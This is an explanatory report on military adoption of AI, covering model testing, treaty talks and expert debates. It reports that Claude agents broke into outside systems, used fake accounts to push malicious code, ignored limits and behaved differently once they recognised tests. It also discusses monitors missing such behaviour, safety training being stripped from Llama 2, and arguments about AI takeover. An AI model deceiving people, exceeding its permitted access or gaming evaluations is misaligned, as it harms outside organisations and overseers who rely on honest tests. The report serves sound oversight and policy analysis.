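To test a missile, engineers list the conditions in which it has to work, such as ranges, weather, targets and jamming. They then fire a sample of missiles in those conditions and count the failures. If none of *n* independent trials fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in a thousand uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

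Missiles are too expensive for testers to fire 3,000 of them, so they rely on simulation and on the regularity of physics. They can make three assumptions that are not safe for a general-purpose model: that a missile that works at 10 and 20 kilometres will almost certainly work at 15, that the next missile off the production line will behave like the last, and that a missile flies the same way on a test range as in a war.

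Testers can't list every input a language model might meet, because it accepts any text, and a small change of wording can produce a different answer. Its failures also cluster. Anthropic's July count was six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 3,000 of those runs would have had a nearly 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But four of the six came from a single exercise, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any one situation. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem, and would have missed it however often they were repeated, because none of them combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no solution inside the permitted area.

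Updates cause a different difficulty, because a new model can be less safe than the one it replaces. A missile design can stay in service for decades, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Mythos 5 was an outlier for recklessness among the models Anthropic tested, so a clean record for an earlier Claude would not have reliably predicted its behaviour. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

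That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a model, unlike a missile, may recognise a test. The two later models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave much better on real systems, or they might wrongly conclude that those are simulated too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models do better because of their training or because they recognise tests. In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had raised the same doubt about the reassuring results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on that model.

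Tests can also fail to find the upper limit of what a model can do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish a ceiling, because too few of its tasks were hard enough. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. The officials drafting the test methods that President Trump ordered in June therefore had little established science to draw on.

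### METR's review of the risk report

In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Among other uncertainties, the company said that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

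METR published its assessment of that section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and found its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

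METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

For a military buyer, the reason for a model's safety rating matters more than the rating itself. A model that is safe because it can't do much becomes less safe with each improvement, and the buyer is paying for improvements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of the software tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold over a two-year contract like the one Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025. Task length doesn't measure danger, and the trend could slow, but a safety judgement based on a model's abilities in July could be out of date before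 a large headquarters has finished installing the model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much fuller access, again found the catastrophic risk low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A buyer could require a fresh assessment of each new version, along with the evidence that the developer withholds from its public reports. The buyer would also have to do some of the assessment itself, because Anthropic judged that customers' use was less likely to lead to catastrophe than use inside the company, and connecting the model to weapons changes that comparison.

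### What isolation, disclosure and research can cover

Defenders of the companies can point out that the system for catching these failures worked, and that few industries publish their near misses in this much detail. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, halted all its cyber tests the same day and had found the first three incidents by the next. The following week it told the affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its account. It later widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing worse. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tighter monitoring and new requirements for contractors.

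But discovering the break-ins took longer than that timetable suggests. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, and the two victims it had contacted by the end of July had noticed nothing. Google's incidents dated from May. Irregular told the companies concerned in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. A delay of months is tolerable when the harm is a leaked password that somebody can change, but a strike on the wrong building takes seconds and can't be undone.

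The search also depended on Anthropic having the records. Anthropic cannot see what its model does on a classified network, so the Pentagon would have to keep the logs and search them itself. It would probably need AI to help, as Anthropic did. But one set of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

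Isolating the model is a stronger safeguard. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the military has long run networks separate from the public one. Isolation protects against accidental contact with outside systems, as long as somebody checks the separation rather than taking a contractor's word for it. It protects less well against a model that finds a way out, as OpenAI's did. It doesn't protect anything on the same network as the model, which on a classified system could include war plans and targeting software. An agent used to attack an enemy's computers can't be fully isolated, because it has to be able to reach them.

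The Pentagon is also funding research into something better than sample testing. AI Quantified, a programme run by its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. The programme started from the premise that methods for this did not yet exist. Such a guarantee is a proof that a system will stay within stated limits if certain assumptions hold. This is most promising for narrow software, such as the program that keeps a drone inside a set area. For a language model, it is hard even to state the limits mathematically, let alone prove that the model stays within them, and retraining the model could invalidate the proof. The proof also doesn't apply if its assumptions are false. Irregular ran its exercises on the assumption that the machines were offline, so even a correct proof about Claude's behaviour offline would have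 guaranteed nothing once they were online.

It may be more practical to prove things about the barrier around the model than about the model itself. A small program that blocks every connection except those on an approved list is simple enough for engineers to check completely, and it works the same way whether or not the model correctly identifies its surroundings. Such a program would have stopped Claude from reaching any of those companies. However, it could not check whether an approved target belonged on the list, and the school in Minab was on a list of approved targets.

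## Militaries outside the United States and the talks on a treaty

A company that runs a military's software on its own computers can close the military's account, which Anthropic could not do with Claude on a classified network. Microsoft did this to part of the Israeli military in September 2025. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot cut users off this way, and researchers for China's army have been using such models since at least 2024.

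### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The system had been running since 2022, and most of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

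Microsoft forbids the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired a law firm to investigate The Guardian's report about Israel's use of it. Because Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their data, the investigators never opened the recordings of phone calls. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and staff messages. Such records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that the data are phone calls. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the records supported parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get for itself. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence that Israel was using Microsoft's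 technology to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work for the ministry, such as cybersecurity. The cut-off came seven weeks after the first article. By then the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, according to The Guardian, whose sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the army had lost no operational capability. He had an incentive to say so, but the claim is plausible, because a unit in that position can rent from another cloud company, buy its own servers, or download a model and run it where no supplier can see it.

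So the company had real power over its service but knew very little about how the customer was using it until it learned from journalists. The unit probably lost money and some weeks of work because of the cut-off, and it would have lost much more if the other large cloud companies had also refused its business. If the customer had been American, the no-disable rule of June 2026 would have required the company to get the government's approval before cutting off the service.

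### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model offline and train it further on their own data. The developer never sees the prompts, so it cannot monitor how the model is used. It also cannot add a filter to copies people already have or withdraw a bad version from them.

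A company that releases a model's weights can attach conditions to the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use and espionage. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institute, published a paper on ChatBIT, a model for military questions that they had built from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters reported on the paper that November. It also found that two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned company that supplies the army's aircraft, had used Llama 2 in work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised, but it could do little else except sue the army in Chinese courts.

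Training a model to refuse military requests before publishing it would not help much either. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

ChatBIT's makers trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues, very few by industry standards, and nobody has shown that soldiers used it. The evidence about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is more recent and much broader. In October 2025 Reuters described a dozen procurement notices from that year in which parts of China's army asked for DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based planning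 system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

That works out at about 200 scenarios a second, but the figure doesn't show whether the assessments were any good. Procurement notices show only what an army wants to buy, and arms makers exaggerate. But the interest is clearly real, and DeepSeek's licences are no longer an obstacle. An early one forbade military use, but the licence for R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, has no such clause.

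Once an army has a model's weights, only people in its own chain of command can stop a particular use of the model. They decide who may run it, what it may connect to and when to switch it off. This can help safety, because the army can keep one version for as long as it likes and test it thoroughly, without a supplier replacing it every few months. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can only publish a warning, which the responsible officers may not see.

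Some Americans want the same independence. Dees (2026) argues in *A retired general's warning* that the Pentagon rents closed models it cannot control, and that Washington should develop open ones that it and its closest allies can audit and change. This would remove the fear that a vendor could block the military's use of a model, but the Pentagon would also lose the vendor's engineers when it already has trouble hiring people who understand these systems.

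### Whether restraint has to be mutual

Dees also makes the competitive argument, which explains much of the Pentagon's impatience. If a safeguard slows down the army that adopts it, a rival without the safeguard will act faster and may win. The careful side would then have lost a war without making AI any safer. Dees asserts that China and its partners are adapting open models for military use without the limits that American companies impose. He offers no documents for this, but the procurement notices that Reuters found support part of it.

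In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. These democracies had accepted the ban in peacetime, but gave it up when Russia, a neighbour that had never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine, became a threat. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on military AI, but neither the United States nor China would sign it, even though it was non-binding.

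The blinding laser is a counter-example. States banned it in 1995, before its use became widespread, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, points out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But armies gave up little, because they had other ways to achieve what a blinding laser does, and they are much less likely to think they would give up little by restricting AI.

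The argument's weakest premise is that safeguards slow an army down. Some do, such as requiring a second officer to check every target. Others, such as testing, mostly prevent failures like the Patriot missile system's in 2003. A rival that skips testing gets its weapons sooner but may find in battle that they don't work. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report, found military writers worried about unreliable AI, poor data and systems that commanders couldn't trust.

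China also favours human control, at least in its public statements. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, and in a 2021 position paper it said such systems should remain under human control. A paper that China submitted to the UN talks in 2022 shows that this position might rule out very little. It called for banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having five features: they are lethal, operate without human control for the entire mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, and the ban would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch.

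China matched one American promise, on nuclear launches, in the Biden-Xi statement of 2024, but nobody can check whether either side keeps it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares this with a problem that Cold War negotiators solved. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can distinguish software this way. Two identical-looking drones can carry different instructions about who picks the target, and an engineer can change those instructions after the inspector leaves.

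The competitive argument is therefore fairly strong against giving up a useful capability in the hope that a rival will do the same. It is much weaker against testing, record-keeping and having enough reviewers, which protect an army's own troops whatever its rival does. If Central Command had applied these measures to a fixed compound in Minab, Iran would have gained no advantage.

### What the UN talks agreed

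The main forum for treaty talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what an agreement might contain. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

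The group worked from a draft that the chair revised repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, test the weapons in realistic simulations, and be able to deactivate them in time. The draft is more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", although it uses "should" rather than "must" for most of the measures.

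The September report omitted some of the detail. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed subjects that still needed work, among them legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and the technical details of testing. These may be the most important omissions for company models. Companies release new versions every few months, and someone ought to review modifications of that kind.

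At that preparatory meeting and in an earlier session of the expert group, states explained what they wanted next:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a binding protocol, because more discussion would settle nothing |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| France | Open to negotiating, but ready to accept less for the sake of consensus |
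| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone, with no stated view on a binding treaty |
| India | More discussion, and no stigma on the technology |
| United States | More time to work out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges between states |
| Turkey | No binding treaty, and no duty to keep constant direct control of a weapon |
| Russia | No new restrictions, with each state choosing its own form of human control |

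Lex International, a Geneva foundation that funds work on the issue, also named Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By the middle of the review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. That is a looser test than endorsing the draft, so this count is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

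The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the major powers that opposed a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an "international instrument" and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

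The Swiss have a point, since the group's earlier mandate was only to formulate possible elements of an instrument, and it now has to draft one. But the same states can block a binding text in 2028 for the reasons they gave in 2026. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without them, as supporters of a landmine ban did. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks. The landmine treaty illustrates the risk, because the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

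### What the Red Cross wants, and what the text leaves out

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to start from the existing draft and add two rules.

One proposed rule would ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts included this second rule, but states later removed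 it.

Neither rule would apply to software that only recommends targets. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human taking part in those steps. A system falls outside that definition if an officer has to approve each target, as Central Command's officers did with Maven. So does a store of intercepted calls that analysts search for people to bomb. The draft asks states to reduce automation bias only in autonomous weapons, although that bias is most dangerous where a human is supposed to check each recommendation.

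The definition could still cover more systems than it seems to. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted its report that the test is what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its operators never used that mode, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires senior review only if the Pentagon intends to use that mode. On the same reading, targeting software connected directly to weapons might count if an engineer could turn off human approval in its settings.

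The chair also addressed Noah Tan's question about the American directive's "specific target group". The chair explained that in the UN text, a specific group is one that people have identified, such as a particular formation. If people give the weapon only a category and it selects which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This is clearer than the directive, but it is a chair's explanation of a non-binding text.

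## Experts who expect catastrophe and experts who expect ordinary failures

Twelve days before the Geneva conference ended, Paul Christiano opened a three-lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, hosted the lectures and shares his alarm.

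Emelia Probasco and Michael Horowitz have inside knowledge of the armed forces and tend to treat military AI as a difficult technology that careful people can manage. All four experts have good credentials, so it helps to identify the premise each argument depends on.

### The takeover argument

Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano said anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can.

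His argument and Hinton's run roughly as follows:

1. Companies may soon build systems much better than people at almost everything. Christiano gives this about a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
2. Training may not give such a system the goals its makers intended, because it rewards answers that score well. Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.
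3. People can't reliably supervise a system much more intelligent than they are. Hinton compared it to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Testing may not help, because models can notice a test and change their behaviour.
4. A system that resisted control could succeed. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that it could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.
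5. Companies and governments may not stop in time. Christiano thinks their ways of assessing risk are too immature to show when things are going wrong. Security at the companies is also weak, so a thief could release a model that its makers were holding back.

The near-term forecast depends mostly on how soon superintelligence arrives. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at one in three if nobody slows down. Dividing 10 per cent by one in three, he seems to think a takeover has very roughly a 30 per cent chance if superintelligence comes that soon. The true figure may be higher, because his 10 per cent allows for a slowdown. Someone who accepted the rest of his argument but gave superintelligence a 1 per cent chance of arriving within the year would put the risk of a takeover at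 about 0.3 per cent.

Over a longer period, the argument for catastrophe depends more on the claim that people can't supervise a more intelligent system. Hinton points out that there are few examples in nature of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. But people build AI systems, and can copy them, reset them or run them through the same situation a thousand times, as Anthropic did with Claude after the break-ins. Christiano doesn't think the problem is hopeless either. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of working, but he hopes that AI systems will help find a solution.

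Christiano's main example in Toronto was the British test in which a Claude agent invented online identities to get malicious code approved. The test shows that a model will deceive people to finish a task, but not that the model wanted power. A system that didn't want power could still resist being switched off because it had not finished its task.

Most of a military's safeguards would do little against this kind of takeover. Directive 3000.09, contracts and commanders deal with systems the military has chosen to use, whereas Christiano thinks a model trained entirely inside a data centre could already be beyond human control. He therefore directs his remedy at the companies, saying of their work to improve algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

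But the armed forces can make a takeover easier or harder. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre doubted that a small group or an AI could seize a political system today. He thought a takeover would probably require a more digitally connected world and much more automated armed forces. If he is right, a military that automates more of its weapons gives a hostile AI more weapons it could seize.

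### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre's "flash war" could happen without superintelligence or misalignment if rival states automate to keep up with each other and their systems escalate faster than people can intervene. Scharre made the comparison with stock markets as early as 2018, in Foreign Policy.

The crash he has in mind happened on 6 May 2010, and US regulators reconstructed it in a joint report that September. An investment company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. This raised the volume, which made the first program sell faster. Buyers withdrew and prices collapsed.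 The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the market losses at about $1 trillion.

An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Nobody wanted the market to crash, and the trading programs largely did what their designers intended. The comparison with war fits best here. In other respects, a war should be harder to start by accident. The programs already had permission to trade, while a weapon can escalate a conflict only if a government lets it fire without human approval. Scharre also concedes that physics slows war down. A missile might arrive in 20 minutes, but an exchange of missiles would take hours, and even a rapid invasion would take days. He knows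 of no accidental war in history, and he doubts that a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

A flash war would also be much harder to end than a flash crash. No one could pause two armies for five seconds, as an exchange can pause trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. The comparison fits cyber conflict best, because it has few of the physical delays. Scharre notes that Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

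His argument therefore depends mainly on whether governments will give software the authority to escalate. He thinks competition will push them to do so. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make bad decisions faster than people can. But Scharre also says militaries can choose how to use the technology.

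Defense One (2015) contrasted the crash with a false alarm in 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the system and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50. The article concluded that a person can act as a "human circuit breaker".

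Petrov could check the satellite warning against an independent source, radar, and the officers who targeted Minab apparently had no such check. A person who sees only what the software shows is much less able to stop a mistake, however sensible that person is.

Scharre wants limits on how far an autonomous system can go before a person must approve further action. This is safer than a stop button, because the system halts if the operator is confused or out of contact. He also suggests an agreement on how rival drones should behave when they meet in peacetime, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. Neither measure would hold back a government that had already decided to fight.

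### The case for people and institutions

In her New York Magazine interview, Probasco described military operators and AI companies as wanting much the same thing. She said the operators are trying to live up to American ideals and want to use these tools "for safe applications", while the companies have "exquisite knowledge" of their technology and are voicing "realistic and well-earned concerns" about its limits. She considered the two sides' contract terms "pretty close", so she wanted them to keep talking and work out where they really differed.

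She gave the interview just before the talks collapsed. She may still have been right that the two sides were close on terms, since Emil Michael told Anthropic much the same in his email of 4 March. But the collapse shows that close terms and good intentions were not enough to secure a deal. Her argument depends on the companies' knowledge reaching the people who use the models and affecting what they do. Operators have a strong interest in this, because they can be the first people a faulty weapon kills. However, they don't decide which supplier the Pentagon keeps, and the officials who do were arguing about authority.

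Horowitz relies on accountability. Software can't be held accountable for a decision, so a chain of people must be, from the officer who uses the software up to the president. A commander who will be held responsible for a bad strike has a reason to demand tests and reject a tool that doesn't work. This is a sensible way to deal with ordinary failures, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how capable AI will become.

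The argument depends on enforcement, and Horowitz himself doubts that this White House will provide it. In his essay on the June memorandum, he wrote that the White House had spent 18 months "demonstrating its belief that executive power has no constraints".

Responsibility can also be hard to assign. The failure at Minab involved intelligence staff, targeting officers, Palantir's software and Hegseth's staff cuts, so each party can blame the others. Blame also comes after the harm, so it is no use after a nuclear war, though it can make the next commander more careful after a wrong strike.

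### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth thinks the main danger is falling behind. NPR reports that in his January speech at SpaceX he called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." He also said that barriers in testing and contracting now counted as "operational risks".

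He argues that faster adoption wins wars, that safeguards slow adoption, and that losing a war would be worse than anything a flawed model is likely to do. The first claim has some support from Iran, where speed probably helped US forces destroy missiles before Iran could launch them. If all three claims are right, delay also kills people, and an official who insists on another month of tests is responsible for some of those deaths.

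One reply is that some mistakes allow no second attempt. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes a warning by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie against "trial and error when there is but a single trial". This is a serious point about nuclear war or a takeover, but Hegseth could say the same about a war with China. Both sides would then be comparing two disasters whose probabilities nobody knows.

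A better reply is that his goal is right but safeguards aren't the obstacle to it. Scharre agrees that the Pentagon needs to move faster, but in his March essay for CNAS he calls it "a fallacy" to think that policies or ethical worries are holding adoption back. He blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. In his 2025 interview he guessed that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI. If so, a month of extra testing would lengthen the delay by less than 2 per cent. The military has since caught up quickly in its use of chatbots, but probably less so in its weapons and training.

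The Pentagon's record gives Scharre some support. The Department of War's January strategy set a six-month deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed that deadline, even though Hegseth had set up a board that could waive its testing rules. They add that when nobody has established where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. This happened to the Army with the Patriot in 2003. Fielding a model early gives soldiers no speed advantage if they avoid using it.

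### "Terminator" and other confusing words

Some of the dispute is only about words. "Terminator" can mean a weapon that picks its own targets as designed, a weapon that malfunctions, or a machine that turns against its makers. Work used the word in the first sense. Anthropic's contract dispute was also about such weapons, although Probasco's interview ran under a headline about whether AI would go "full Terminator". An officer who calls the Terminator a fantasy may mean only that machines won't rebel, but a listener may think the officer means that nobody is building autonomous weapons.

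In 2023, an Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a drone that killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept interfering with its mission. News outlets reported it as a real test, but it was a thought experiment. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the correction didn't settle whether such a drone could exist.

Experts also use "control" in different senses. Horowitz considers humans in control if a responsible person authorised the use of force and can answer for it, while Christiano requires that they be able to stop the system. A missile that nobody can call back after launch meets Horowitz's standard but not Christiano's, even if the two men agree on every fact about it. "Imperfect alignment" is just as ambiguous. Hegseth may have meant a model that makes ordinary errors or refuses some requests, while Christiano worries about one that pursues the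 wrong goal and hides it.

In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) want the armed services, other agencies and foreign governments to adopt common terms. That would help, but the experts would still disagree about how capable models will become, whether military discipline works on them, and whether institutions will follow their own rules.

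### How capable, and how soon

Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, while Scharre expected that in perhaps 30 or 40 years war would be too fast for people to manage. These forecasts are closer than they look because Christiano is predicting what companies will build and Scharre is predicting what armies will adopt. Scharre also thinks it "kind of bonkers" to deny that AI of human ability or beyond could transform society within a few decades.

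Scharre's schedule already looks too slow in places. He expected that over some 15 to 20 years, AI would suggest more courses of action to commanders and digest more intelligence reports before commanders saw them. Maven's language model could already suggest courses of action when he said this. He also expected the time from spotting a target to giving artillery the data to shrink from hours to minutes within a decade. By May 2026, the Pentagon was claiming that part of its targeting process took seconds, though it didn't define the measure. Scharre admits that progress keeps surprising him.

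Sceptics expect less for a different reason. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the conditions that make AI succeed in business may not hold in war, because AI depends on data and information in war is often incomplete or unreliable. The Iran campaign weakens this argument for targeting, where the Pentagon had years of images to learn from. The argument remains strong for a surprise nuclear attack, because there are no real examples to train AI on. That is a reason to keep AI out of decisions about such an attack, but governments may not do so.

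Probasco's and Horowitz's arguments depend on models remaining tools whose mistakes people can notice and correct. Armed forces will have time to learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft, if that stays true for 20 years, but not if Christiano is right about the next year or two.

### Whether military discipline carries over to software

Soldiers are dangerous, cleverer than their commanders expect and sometimes disobedient, and armies already control them through selection, training, orders and punishment. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants the Pentagon to treat AI agents in much the same way. He runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, giving them a mission and a statement of his intent. He argues that the Pentagon should qualify agents on real tasks and put them under commanders who understand what they can do.

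Nichols accepts that an agent, unlike a person, doesn't become answerable for carrying out an order, so this part of discipline doesn't carry over and the commander has to own all the risk. That fits Horowitz's view. It also makes the commander's job harder, because the threat of punishment, which helps keep a soldier in line, has no obvious equivalent for software.

A model would also be harder to qualify than a soldier. Nichols notes that in METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can trust a sergeant who plans overnight operations to read a map, but can't assume that a model that succeeds at hard tasks will succeed at easy ones. The model would therefore have to qualify on many more tasks, and again after each update. Every copy of a model also has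 the same flaws, whereas one soldier's bad habit stays with that soldier.

Soldiers can also follow orders that can't be written down precisely. Scharre's example is an order that allows soldiers to defend themselves but tells them not to start a war. People usually understand what this means even when the two parts conflict. Language models handle such instructions better than older software did, and they might have reasoned as well as Petrov did, but Scharre doubts they would do so reliably. The break-ins support his doubt, because Mythos 5 was much more likely to ignore a limit it had read a few steps earlier.

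Disobedience sometimes prevents disaster. Scharre points out that dictatorships have fallen when troops refused to fire on protesters. A perfectly obedient weapon would remove that check, but the Pentagon was trying to avoid models that can refuse orders when it demanded models without company limits. The military wants a model that refuses only unlawful orders, and nobody knows how to train one reliably.

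### Whether institutions will keep their own rules

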